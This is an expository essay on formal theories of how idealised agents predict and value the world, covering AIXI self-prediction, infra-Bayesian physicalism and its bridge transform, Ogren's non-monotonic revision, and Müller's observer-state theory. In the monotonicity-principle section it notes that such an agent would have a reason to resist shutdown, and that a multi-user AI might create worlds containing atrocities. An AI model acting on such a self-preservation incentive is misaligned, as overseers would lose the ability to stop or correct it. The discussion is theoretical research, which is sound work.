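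Wyeth and Hutter's negative result uses an environment in which each percept copies the action before it. For some uncomputable infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same run stays above a fixed positive number because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses. The mixture behind joint AIXI therefore does not dominate AIXI's, and the usual proof of convergence fails. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own behaviour lies outside its hypothesis space, so there is no guarantee that its actual actions will resemble any it predicts.

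If a deterministic environment in the class keeps producing percepts, the probability that the rescaled prior assigns to the actual next percept approaches 1, whatever actions an adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open, and they have no bound on how fast the learning happens. They also describe a mixture that turns each joint hypothesis into a rule from actions to percepts, then updates the weights on percepts alone. This mixture dominates both joint AIXI's mixture and ordinary AIXI's. In the bulb example, it would leave the probability at 1/2.

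Meulemans and colleagues accept that actions are evidence and concentrate on making the agent's predictions accurate. Their agent updates its beliefs after its own action and again after the percept. When planning, it predicts what each action would lead to and ignores its own forecast of what it will do. This requires what they call a grain of uncertainty, meaning that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. Otherwise, predicting what would follow an action it was sure not to take would require dividing by zero. Including one universe with completely random actions and percepts is enough to meet the condition.

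Meulemans and colleagues require the hypothesis space to contain the actual universe, agent included, and call this condition a grain of truth. It ensures that the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the truth. The condition is hard to meet because the hypotheses must include agents that use the mixture to predict, and the mixture is an average over those same hypotheses. To meet it, they introduce an oracle that answers questions about the mixture's own predictions, and they prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists. With this oracle, all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. An older device, the reflective oracle, avoids both restrictions but may assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish.

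*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The oracle is uncomputable, but a program can approach its answers over time, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the method underrated. They add that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a one-off game where each does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, because it can reason that its copy will choose as it does. But treating actions as evidence also makes the problem of dogmatic priors worse. Such a prior deters an ordinary agent from an action by making it believe that the environment punishes disobedience. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues can avoid an action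 merely because it takes that action as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. They prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response.

### Which obstacles observation priors share

The choice of reference machine and the conflict between convergence and computability are problems for both phenomenalist and physicalist priors. Leike and Hutter's bad priors are defined over percepts and contain no physics. The results on self-prediction also concern sequences of actions and percepts, so a phenomenalist agent faces the same difficulties when it tries to predict its own behaviour. A system that only predicts and never acts avoids these self-prediction difficulties.

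The format problem arises only for physicalist priors, because observation streams already have a format. The need to divide a world's probability among the places in it is also specific to physicalist priors. A Solomonoff predictor may contain programs that simulate the corridor and print one room's readings, but it weights them by length like any other program and doesn't need to count the agents in the corridor. Representing the heat in Soares's game also requires a physicalist hypothesis, because the heat depends on the hardware that does the agent's thinking.

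## Infra-Bayesian physicalism, step by step

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism compares worlds by the programs they run, so each physical theory can describe states in its own format. An agent is also a program, so it can look for itself in a world by checking whether that world runs its code.

### Computational universes and physical states

The construction starts with a finite set of programs and a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe assigns one output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. With two programs that each output a bit, Γ has four members. Only one of them is correct, but an agent with limited computing power may not know which, just as most people don't know the hundredth digit of pi. Each computational universe assigns an output even to programs that never finish. Kosoy explained in the AXRP interview with Filan that this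 isn't a problem because no evidence could contradict those outputs.

Each hypothesis also has its own finite set of physical states, Φ. A state can be a whole history of the world. The hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. It has to be joint because physical facts often depend on mathematical ones. For example, if someone runs a program on a working computer, the number on the screen depends on what the program outputs.

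### Beliefs as sets of weights

A Bayesian's belief is a single probability distribution. Kosoy and Appel use a set of distributions to represent Knightian uncertainty, because an agent inside the universe cannot hold a complete description of something larger than itself. In Kosoy's example of how a single distribution can fail, the even-numbered bits of a stream follow a rule and the agent knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian might treat the odd bits as fair coin flips when only a third of them are 1s, and this mistake can stop it from learning the rule for the even bits. A set of distributions can describe the even bits without committing to a distribution for the odd ones.

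The members of the set are contributions, which assign non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. The set must be closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. If it contains a contribution, it must also contain every smaller one. The agent judges a loss function f by the worst case:

Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(z) × f(z)

The upper probability of an event is the largest weight that any member of the set gives it.

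Weights may total less than 1 because of how the agent handles counterfactuals. To consider what would follow if a program output 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that give no weight to any other output. Suppose a contribution gives 0.3 to output 0 and 0.7 to output 1. The agent discards it but keeps a smaller contribution, also in the set, that gives 0.3 to output 0 and nothing to output 1.

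### What the bridge transform does

Kosoy and Appel work out which programs a world runs using a set α, which contains the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The world runs a program if every member of α gives that program the same output. For a program that multiplies 7 by 9, if α includes one computational universe where the answer is 63 and another where it is 42, then nothing in the physical world depends on the answer. In such a world, nobody has done the multiplication on a working calculator or counted the coins in seven rows of nine.

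The bridge transform, Br, takes a belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. It returns a belief about triples (y, α, x). A contribution ω belongs to Br(Θ) exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. ω gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ(s∗ω)) belongs to Θ.

The expression in condition 2 stands for three operations. First, s∗ replaces each y with s(y) and leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ deletes the weight on any triple whose new y lies outside α, and pr drops α from what is left. If we change the outputs of programs that the world does not run, the agent must still consider the result possible. An agent therefore cannot be certain of a program's output in a world that does not run the program.

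Kosoy and Appel justify this definition mostly by its mathematical properties. The definition could still be improved. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application of the theory, objects that allowing every function s seems unnatural when the members of Γ are lists of program outputs.

With ordinary probabilities, the transform is useless because it implies that every program runs. Suppose a Bayesian gives a program's outputs, 0 and 1, a probability of 0.5 each, in a world with only one physical state. If all the weight is on triples where the program does not run, and s turns every output into 0, nothing gets deleted and output 0 has a weight of 1. The Bayesian's belief allows it at most 0.5, so condition 2 fails. A contribution can therefore keep its full weight of 1 only if the program runs, and the same goes for every other program.

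Counterfactuals about the agent's own choices fail too. If a Bayesian agent is certain it will turn a switch on, "off" has zero weight and therefore zero expected loss, so it looks like a perfect choice.

### One program and one lamp

Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about which. The physical world is a lamp whose chance of being on may depend on the output:

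| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The upper probability that the world does not run the program is the largest total weight that can be placed on "not run". Under condition 2, s can turn every output into 0, which limits this weight to 0.9 with the lamp on and 0.1 with it off. But s can also turn every output into 1, which lowers the limit for "on" to 0.4. The upper probability is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

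Kosoy and Appel proved that for one program with two outputs, this upper probability is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two rows. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries, which here is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

The two rows can also be written as a mixture. Half the time, the world does not run the program and lights the lamp with probability 0.8. The other half, it runs the program and lights the lamp exactly when the output is 0. The lamp is therefore lit with probability 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 for output 0 and 0.4 for output 1, as in the table. The upper probability of "not run" would be 1 if the two rows were identical and 0 if they had no overlap, in which case the agent could be sure that the world runs the program.

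The transform cannot rule out that the world runs the program. The upper probability that the world runs it is 1 whatever the table contains, because a more detailed description of the lamp might depend on the program.

### Finding the agent by its code

The agent's own program, G, takes a history of actions and observations as input and outputs the next action. G run on each history counts as a separate program, and Γ assigns an output to each. An agent can know its own code, since programmers have standard ways to write a program that prints its own code. The agent can therefore use the bridge transform to find out which histories the world runs G on.

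Kosoy's example is an agent that sees a red room and lifts its left or right hand. The agent compares how the physical world would be if G output "left" on seeing a red room with how it would be if G output "right". If the two differ, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. Likewise, in the room with two lamps, G's output determines whether lamp A is on, so this world runs G.

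This replaces Hutter's locator, the separate program that finds the observer in a simulated universe. Kosoy and Appel conclude that their hypotheses need no bridge rules and so avoid the length those rules would add. However, the joint belief still has to link G's outputs to physical states, and specifying that link takes bits. The number of bits depends on the prior, and Kosoy and Appel have not defined a simplicity prior for these hypotheses. Kosoy suggested adapting Solomonoff's construction to machines that consult an oracle, with the oracle as the source of Knightian uncertainty. A reduction in length is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

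The number of copies also no longer matters under this theory. A world that runs G on a given history once has the same α as a world that runs it 80 times. Kosoy thinks the number of copies has no good definition. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how to count one computer that performs each step twice to catch errors, or one with thicker wires.

Copies with different histories remain distinct. In the corridor of infinitely many rooms, some copies of the agent read 1 next and others read 0. The theory therefore doesn't need to weight the rooms, but it also gives the agent no probability of reading 1. The hypothesis that the world runs every program usually has little influence on the agent's choice, because everything happens in that world whatever the agent does.

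### How the agent compares policies

A policy, π, specifies an action for every history. To score one, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, since their physical states have no common format. It then drops the physical states and mixes the results using its prior probabilities. The combined belief concerns only pairs (y, α), and the score is the worst expected loss among contributions that fit the policy:

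L(π) = max Σ ω(y, α) × L(y, α), over the contributions ω that give weight only to pairs consistent with π

The agent picks the policy with the lowest score.

Kosoy and Appel count a pair as consistent with π if G follows π on every real history. A history is real if the world ran G at every earlier step and G chose the actions that the history records. If the agent has a computer for running experiments, the computer must also have returned correct results. The rule excludes other histories because someone could run G with false memories, and an agent that held itself responsible for what it did then could never trust its memory enough to learn.

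The definition depends on an unbroken sequence of inputs, so sleep or general anaesthesia does not interrupt a history if the agent resumes where it left off. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative because they have proved only one result in its favour.

### Why value attaches to computations

In the scoring formula, L takes a pair (y, α) as input, not a physical state. A designer who cares about paperclips might prefer to score the states in Φ directly, but Φ changes from one hypothesis to the next, and the best theory of physics may not include the concept of a paperclip.

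Kosoy and Appel reject the obvious repair, which is to require every hypothesis to include a map from its physical states to a fixed value ontology, Φ₀, in which paperclips do appear. They object that the map is another bridge rule, which lengthens the hypothesis and makes strange laws easy to state. Once the map has picked out the paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add a law that doubles a constant of physics whenever all of them are red. They also worry about a world whose inhabitants deliberately store a picture of our world in their own world's simplest physical variables. The map for that world could be very short, which would make that world look more probable than ours.

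Kosoy and Appel define value over Γ because it is the same for all hypotheses. On this view, a paperclip maximiser wants the universe to run a simulation of physics that contains many paperclips, and someone who cares about other people wants the universe to run the computations that make up good lives.

This commits the agent to computationalism, the view that a simulation of a thing is as real as the thing. In the interview, Filan imagined a quantum world with a simulated classical world inside it, and a classical world with a simulated quantum world inside it. If both run the same computations, the agent cannot prefer one to the other. It also cannot want chairs if physics is classical but sofas if physics is quantum. Kosoy finds this liberating, because our own world might be a simulation, and people would not care about their friends any less if it were. But the theory cannot express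 a preference for an actual garden over a simulated one.

### Loss functions for selfish agents, hidden states and gliders

A selfish agent has an ordinary loss function over complete lives, where a life, d, is a full sequence of its actions and observations. Its loss over computations is

L(y, α) = min over experienced histories h of [max over lives d that continue h of L(d)]

A history is experienced if it is real and the world runs G on it. Suppose one copy of the agent completes a life with a loss of 0.2. Another stops early, and the lives it could have gone on to live have losses between 0.1 and 0.9. The formula assigns the second copy a loss of 0.9, from its worst possible continuation. It then takes the minimum across copies, so the overall loss is that of the best-off copy, 0.2.

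Kosoy and Appel used this loss function to check the theory against the ordinary setting. They translated hypotheses about actions and observations into physicalist ones, with complete lives as the physical states, and proved that the translation doesn't change any policy's expected loss. The proof excludes worlds where a predictor simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, because a selfish agent would count the simulation as one of its own experiences.

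To handle states that the agent never observes, the designer supplies a program T and an observation rule E. T takes the current state, the agent's action and a choice by nature, and outputs the next state. E gives the observation that each state produces. A history of states counts as real if the agent experiences the visible part, every observation agrees with E, and the world runs T at each step with the recorded result. The loss is then calculated with the same minimum and maximum, but over histories that include the hidden states. In the two-lamp room, nature's choice could be whether lamp B is lit. If each hypothesis links its lamps to T, programs S and O would run T on different inputs, and the agent could prefer one program to the other.

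The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by a fixed rule, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. For an agent that wants as many gliders as possible, the designer considers finite patches of the grid's history, each of which must include all the earlier cells that determine its later ones. A patch is real if the world runs the update rule that produces it. The agent assumes the worst about the rest of the grid and takes the best real patch. Ten simulations with one glider each are therefore no better than one such simulation, but a single simulation with ten gliders is better than either.

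Kosoy and Appel would treat diamonds the same way, starting from a theory of physics that can define "diamond". Choosing the theory is part of deciding what the word means. They leave open what to do if the theory involves chance.

### The monotonicity principle

A loss function in the original theory can never go up because the world runs more programs. To see what this rules out, take a selfish agent with no memory that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The world may run it on neither input, on one of them or on both. Its losses must then satisfy

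L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both)

Suppose the designer sets L(green) at 0.9 and L(neither) at 0.5, so that the green room is worse for the agent than neither. The agent can never rule out that the world is running it in the green room, and it plans for the worst case. It therefore acts as if "neither" also had a loss of 0.9.

The reason is the one-sidedness already seen with the lamp. If Br(Θ) contains a contribution, it also contains every version of it in which the world runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel want this because any description of the world may be coarse. For example, there might be finer structure beneath quantum fields that runs programs nobody knows about, perhaps including some that simulate people suffering.

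As a result, death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of itself is never bad. The agent therefore has a reason to resist being shut down. For an agent that cares about the wider world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and adding another causally separate world never makes things worse. Most people disagree, since they can imagine worlds so bad that it would be better if those worlds did not exist.

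Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, with the one they found most plausible first:

- Humans may not be perfect physicalists. They may need a theory of observation-based agents living in a physical universe, with an extra part that predicts which copy "I" will be.
- The formalism may be wrong. Keeping only the contributions in which the world runs as little as possible would remove the principle, but they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.
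- Nobody has died before, so a reasonable prior leaves some probability that death is not the end. A preference for death over extreme suffering could then reflect doubt about what death is.
- People should accept the principle.

They also argued that an AI that learned its user's values and then obeyed the principle would usually do well by that user. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, or if it created several separate worlds and some were terrible. They admitted that an AI serving several users could have a motive to create such worlds, since it might build one to suit Alice that contained things Bob considers atrocities.

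One critic argues that the problem lies in infra-Bayesianism itself. Suppose an agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years so that a child gets an ice cream, and that each exact copy of an experience matters less than the one before. The agent plans for the worst case, in which the unobserved parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, already contain a vast number of copies of this torture but none of the child enjoying the ice cream. One more copy of the torture then adds almost nothing, while the child's enjoyment counts in full, so the agent accepts the deal.

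Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes that assumption because the assumption behaves well when descriptions become finer, but nobody has shown that a learning agent needs it. The reply is correct, so the argument does not refute infra-Bayesianism as a whole, but it does show that this kind of pessimism can go badly wrong when an agent extends it to places it cannot observe.

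Kosoy later suggested "transcartesian" agents, whose hypotheses also specify the actions and observations of a particular human user. The loss can then be any function of the user's history, whether or not it obeys the principle. But each hypothesis has to include the user's location, which brings back the extra length of a bridge rule.

### Ogren's revision

Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory without the principle in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), using mathematics that Kosoy worked out. A hypothesis in this version is a set of contributions over pairs (y, α), where y is a member of α, and it must satisfy a weaker form of condition 2. If a hypothesis allows a world that leaves several computational universes open, it must allow each of them to be the correct one. It no longer has to allow for the world running more programs than the hypothesis describes.

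Physical theories enter the framework through a "conservative" bridge transform. It takes the original transform, selects the contributions with as few programs running as possible, and then adds whatever the weaker condition requires. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. Designers can now penalise a world for running a program, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off copy.

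This is close to the workaround that Kosoy and Appel considered in 2021, and it has part of the drawback they expected. Under the original transform, an agent that narrowed its beliefs never gained new possibilities about which programs run. Ogren gives a counterexample showing that this can happen under the conservative transform. The example is a world with one physical state and one program, about which the agent knows nothing. The transform implies that the program does not run. If the agent then becomes certain of the program's output, the transform implies that the program does run, which the earlier belief had ruled out.

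Kosoy also thinks the old principle still applies to learning. An agent can find out that a program is running, but it cannot become confident that a program is not running. A designer can now tell an agent to prevent suffering computations, but the agent may never be able to confirm that it has succeeded.

### Quantum mechanics, objectivity and learning

The most detailed application of the theory so far is to quantum mechanics. In 2022 Kosoy expected the theory to describe a single world with ordinary randomness, except when agents performed strange experiments on themselves. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* tests this on a toy agent with a memory tape. The standard quantum rule gives the probabilities for each measurement separately, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated.

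The paper gives counterexamples to the single-world claim, because the universe can run the agent on two incompatible histories. The upper probability that the agent does not observe an event also differs from the textbook probability, but it is close to 1 for events that are very unlikely by the textbook rule and close to 0 for those that are very likely. This result is weaker than Kosoy had hoped, but it shows that the transform can recover roughly the right statistics from a real physical theory.

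There may also be no objective fact about which programs a world runs. If a hypothesis assigns certainty to a mathematical fact, the bridge transform always treats the physical world as settling that fact, even though the certainty may belong only to the agent. Kosoy and Appel answer that an agent that has learned a fact is itself a physical object that encodes it. That helps with facts the agent has learned, but they have no theorem showing that different agents in one universe would agree on which programs it runs. Kosoy has since renamed the theory "Formal Computational Realism", partly because it treats a physical theory as meaningless until someone combines it with beliefs about computations.

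The largest gap is in learning. Kosoy and Appel's original work proved no regret bounds, which are limits on how much worse an agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy expected at least a simple bound to hold, in which an agent that could learn which universe it was in from a harmless experiment would do about as well as if it had always known.

In 2025, Ogren still described the missing learning theory as the biggest hole. Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning for an agent that first runs programs on a trusted simulator and then writes a controller to act in the world. The agent learns about mathematics but keeps a fixed prior over physics, since one wrong experiment on the physical world could do permanent harm. The definition sets a limit on regret that a good learner should meet, but Kosoy has not yet proved that any algorithm meets it.

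## Whether the two kinds of prior predict different things

Kosoy and Appel wanted to replace reasoners like AIXI partly because they thought such reasoners would form bad expectations about the world. But Solomonoff's mixture contains every physicalist predictor that a computer can run, which limits how much worse its predictions can be than theirs.

### A physicalist predictor inside the mixture

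Let ρ be a computable physicalist predictor. It simulates many possible rooms, weights them by a prior over worlds, works out what the sensor would register in each, and outputs a probability for the next reading. Whatever happens inside it, ρ assigns probabilities to observation streams, so Solomonoff's mixture M includes it. If ρ has a description length of K(ρ) bits, then for every stream x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(x)

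The dominance inequality from the convergence theorem still applies when the physicalist predictor ρ replaces the stream's true source, so M's total log loss never exceeds ρ's by more than K(ρ) bits. This is true even if ρ's physics is wrong.

Suppose ρ takes 1,000 bits to describe. The table shows how often M can do badly compared with ρ, assuming M never does better than ρ on other readings.

| Probability M gives to the actual reading, relative to ρ | Extra loss each time | Most times this can happen |
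|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 100 |
| 2^(−1,000) | 1,000 bits | 1 |

Leike and Hutter give a similar limit on wrong guesses. On a deterministic computable stream, the number of wrong guesses Solomonoff's predictor makes is at most a fixed multiple of the stream's description length. Using a different reference machine changes this limit only by a constant.

The converse bound holds if the physicalist prior also dominates M, meaning that ρ(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M(x) for some constant c and every x. Hutter's sum over pairs of a universe program and a locator meets this condition because it lets a bare stream count as a universe. If the locator that copies the stream out takes 20 bits, c is 20. A computer can only approximate this sum from below, but that is enough for M to include it. The two priors then stay within a constant factor of each other on every stream, as the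 Solomonoff priors of two reference machines do. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) compares this to a fair coin and an almost fair one. But a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time is about 400 million times as likely as a fair coin to produce 1,000 heads in a row, and the ratio keeps growing with longer runs.

No computable ρ can meet the condition. Putnam's construction yields a computable stream on which ρ never gives the actual next reading a probability above 1/2. After a million readings, ρ's total log loss is at least a million bits, while M's is little more than the 1,000 bits it takes to describe ρ. A physicalist prior that doesn't count a bare stream as a world can fail in the same way. This exclusion saves some bits early on if it is justified, but otherwise the losses may never stop growing. On total log loss alone, the observation prior is the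 safer choice.

### What a limit on total error leaves open

The 1,000-bit limit does not restrict when the errors occur, so M could lose nearly all of those bits on one important reading. Kosoy and Appel observe that Solomonoff's method discards bad hypotheses quickly but may take a long time to separate the few good ones. Suppose a wrong hypothesis starts 20 bits ahead of the right one, and the two disagree once every 10,000 readings, with the wrong one losing one bit each time. The right hypothesis then needs 200,000 readings to catch up. Kosoy and Appel also warn that a hypothesis in which simulators produce the agent's inputs may have a shorter bridge rule than the true hypothesis and make the same predictions until a moment the simulators choose.

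The limit also covers only readings that follow actions the agent takes. If an agent's prior deters it from ever using a switch, being wrong about what the switch would do adds nothing to its loss. Even an agent that experiments can learn slowly while its total loss stays small. In Kosoy and Appel's example, an agent types a password and gets a reward only if it is right. With a password of 20 binary digits, an agent that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 tries on average. Yet its total log loss in predicting the results is exactly 20 bits, whether it succeeds on the first try or the last, because the probabilities of all the failures and the final success always multiply to 1 in 2^20.

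Finally, the inequality requires a single number, ρ(x). An infra-Bayesian physicalist may not have one, because it plans for the worst case over a set of distributions. M dominates every computable distribution in the set, but the agent's choices need not be optimal under any of them. A set can also express knowledge that M learns slowly, such as a rule that covers only some of the symbols in a stream.

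### The cost of bridge rules

Kosoy and Appel argue that bridge rules weaken the case for a simplicity prior, which rests on the expectation that the world follows simple laws. An environment program for AIXI also needs bridge rules that link those laws to the agent's readings and movements, and Kosoy and Appel suspect that these rules take more bits than the laws. They add that, before any data arrive, such an agent finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in space as that it is a robot, because linking readings to a clump of dust takes about as many bits as linking them to a robot's camera.

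Nobody knows whether the laws or the bridge rule would take more bits, since Hutter's estimate for locating a person left out the code that recognises one. The dust-clump hypothesis matters less, because data soon rule it out. If it predicts readings no better than coin flips, and the robot hypothesis predicts them almost with certainty, ten readings shift the odds by about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the robot hypothesis.

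A long bridge rule could do more harm to an agent that has to experiment. Kosoy and Appel cite a guarantee for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Under this guarantee, the time needed to reach a given level of performance grows with the square of the agent's initial uncertainty in bits. If bridge rules raise that uncertainty from 1,000 bits to 2,000, the time quadruples. This is a reasonable worry, but it applies equally to a physicalist who uses locators. Infra-Bayesian physicalism might avoid it, although nobody has proved that its agents learn faster.

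### A towel over the camera

Some events are easy to describe in terms of readings but hard to describe in terms of physics. For example, when someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, every pixel goes black. A program can include the rule "once every pixel is black, print only zeros from then on" with a few extra bits. A program that added the same exception to the laws of physics would have to pick out this camera from everything else in the universe. Kosoy and Appel conclude that an agent like AIXI would be very unsure what happens after the towel lands, even though a towel should not change the laws of physics.

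Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, describes a simple stream that shows the same effect. Suppose Solomonoff's predictor has received n ones and nothing else. The probability it gives to a 0 next is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the description length of the number n. This is about 1/n for most n, but higher for round numbers, which have shorter descriptions. If 2^20 (1,048,576) takes 10 bits to describe and a typical number near it takes 20, the predictor gives a 0 after exactly 2^20 ones about 1,000 times the probability it gives a 0 after a typical nearby number of ones.

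How much this matters in the towel example depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose the exception adds 12 bits to a program that otherwise describes the room correctly. The odds against it are then 4,096 to 1, and if the picture returns when the towel comes off, the predictor has lost less than a thousandth of a bit by considering it. There are many possible exceptions, so their combined weight could be much larger, but covering the camera once rules out most of those that concern the first blackout. An agent that chooses its actions could have a lasting problem, because if the possibility of the exception keeps it from ever covering its camera, it never learns that nothing happens.

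The argument also applies to some physicalist priors. In Hutter's pairs, the universe program can follow ordinary physics while the locator copies the camera's pixels until they all go black and then prints zeros. This exception adds the same 12 bits as before. The towel example is therefore an objection to any prior with freely chosen bridge rules, even a prior over worlds. To avoid it, a designer has to restrict or eliminate bridge rules.

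### The agent's origin and its end

Kosoy and Appel also object that an observation-based agent learns nothing from the fact that it exists. Such an agent takes its own existence as given, so it has no origin to explain. People, however, count evolution's account of their origin as evidence for the theory, which they can then use to predict, for instance, that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

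But evolution also predicts fossils and resistant bacteria, and a program gains weight under M by predicting these, just as it does by predicting any other readings. The objection is stronger for an agent that has observed very little. A physicalist agent that knows its own code can immediately ask which worlds would run it. A designer could give M similar information by putting the agent's code at the start of its observation stream. If the code is long enough, the shortest programs that print it may be ones that simulate a world in which someone writes it.

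The end of the stream is a harder case. Bensinger objected that a program with a stopping rule is longer than one that carries on, and AIXI's defenders replied that a semimeasure's missing probability can represent death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) develops that reply and proves that, for a reward-maximising agent, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always zero. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers another interpretation, in which the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next, and its authors know of no strong argument that this probability tends to match the chance of death. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a fictional defender adds that the agent can learn about death from experience, because M will come to rely on a program that models bodies if that program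 predicts best. Bensinger answers that such a program would first have to outpredict all its rivals on the agent's ordinary readings. The dominance inequality cannot settle this, because no reading arrives after death, so M loses nothing for having expected another reading.

### Müller's theory of observer states

So far the question has been how well an observation prior copes with an external world. Müller instead takes observations as basic and derives the appearance of a world from them. An observer state is a finite string of bits that records everything in an observer's memory and current observations, whether conscious or not. Müller makes three assumptions:

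1. At each moment, an observer is in some observer state x.
2. The next state is x0 or x1, and the chance of each is P(b | x), where b is the new bit and P is Solomonoff's prior, rescaled so that the two chances add up to 1.
3. The theory predicts only what is the same for every universal reference machine.

In Müller's theory, P is the law that determines what happens, so these chances are not the observer's beliefs. In his example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of moving into a state of falling, even if it is too simple to expect anything. Solomonoff used M to guess what an unknown source would do next, but Müller's theory has no source behind the stream.

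Müller is motivated by questions about future experience that physics leaves unanswered. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate their brain asks a doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" Physics describes the patient now and the running program later, but not whether the patient will wake up as that program. No outside test can settle the question, since the simulated person will say yes either way. Müller proposes that induction, which works wherever people can check it, also holds in cases like this one, where they can't.

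The central theorem concerns any computable probability measure μ on infinite streams. If the bits arrive with chances P, then

P{P(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) → 0 for both values of b} ≥ 2^(−K(μ))

With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the observer's real chances will come to match those of μ as the string grows. This is because, by Solomonoff's theorem, P's predictions converge to μ's on a set of streams that has probability 1 under μ, and by dominance, that set has probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) under P.

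When this happens, a short program approximately generates the observer's future. The program also has internal states that it never outputs. It starts in a simple state and becomes more complicated as it runs. The observer can use a model of these internal states to predict what comes next, such as pain after a brick falls towards a foot. Müller identifies this computation with the observer's external world, and its simple initial state with the Big Bang. On this view, the world is a useful tool for prediction, and the observer is not fundamentally part of it.

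A second theorem is about other people. Suppose Alice's world contains a pattern, Bob, that stores a growing string of bits. Alice can use the laws of her world to calculate the chances of Bob's next bits, while Müller's postulates give Bob the chances P. Müller proves that the two converge with probability 1 under the laws of Alice's world. The proof assumes that a program can locate Bob's string in that world, and that the string keeps growing and never loses a bit. Alice and Bob then share a world in the sense that Bob will most probably see what Alice expects to observe him seeing.

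The first theorem gives only a lower bound. For a law that takes 20 bits to describe, the guaranteed chance is about one in a million, and for one that takes 16,000 bits it is 2^(−16,000). Müller does not know whether the chances converge to some computable measure with total probability 1. The bound is larger for a stream of coin flips than for any physics with people in it, since coin flips have a much shorter description. A defender can answer that an observer state full of human memories already rules out most such streams. That seems right, but then the memories explain much of why we find ourselves in a lawful world.

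### Boltzmann brains and switched-off simulations

Müller's theory agrees with physics in ordinary cases, so it can conflict with physicalist expectations only in unusual ones. For example, a camera might film Times Square and add each picture to a recording. If physics is computable, the probabilities that P gives to the next pictures converge to those that physics gives.

Müller imagines a universe with one Bob, who lives on a planet, and 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly the same observer state. If each of them gets an equal share of probability, Bob should expect his surroundings to dissolve into noise. In Müller's theory, the number of copies is irrelevant, and what matters is which programs explain Bob's state:

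- A program that searches the universe for random fluctuations can be short, but it has almost no chance of hitting on Bob's memories.
- A program that searches for a fluctuation with exactly those memories has to contain them, so it is very long.
- A program that simulates the universe and follows the man on the planet is fairly short and has a much better chance of producing his memories.

The last program has the most weight, so Bob will most probably go on seeing an ordinary planet.

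A physicalist who weights places by the length of their locators can reach the same conclusion for much the same reason. The case therefore separates Müller from physicalists who give equal shares to all matching observers, but not from physicalists in general. Müller and the physicalist who weights by locator length still disagree about what Bob is. For Müller, it makes no sense to ask whether Bob is really the man on the planet or one of the fluctuations, because Bob is the observer state that all of them contain.

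The two kinds of prior differ more sharply over what happens when a simulation is switched off. Suppose Charlie lives in a simulated world that receives no data from outside once it is running, and someone shuts the computer down. A physicalist would normally expect Charlie's experiences to stop. Müller holds that the probabilities of what she experiences next depend only on her observer state. The simulated world is still the best explanation of that state, so she will most probably go on experiencing it. He compares the simulation to a film, which can be destroyed without affecting its characters.

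If the operator instead places a giant pink rabbit next to Charlie's house, the figure on the screen will look surprised. But Charlie herself will still probably experience the simpler world without the rabbit. Müller calls the figure a "probabilistic changeling". If a simulation exchanges information with the outside world for long enough, that world becomes part of the best explanation of Charlie's state, and the operator's choices then do affect what she experiences.

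The theory has a similar consequence for death. In one of Müller's examples, Alice expects with 99 percent probability that a meteorite will kill Bob. Yet Bob's observer state must still have a successor, so from his point of view something always comes next. The rescaling in the second assumption removes the missing probability that could otherwise represent death, so Bob's survival is better seen as built into the theory than as a discovery. Müller says that working out what Bob would experience requires a version of the theory with forgetting, and he suspects that Bob would lose most of his memory.

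### Objections to Müller's theory

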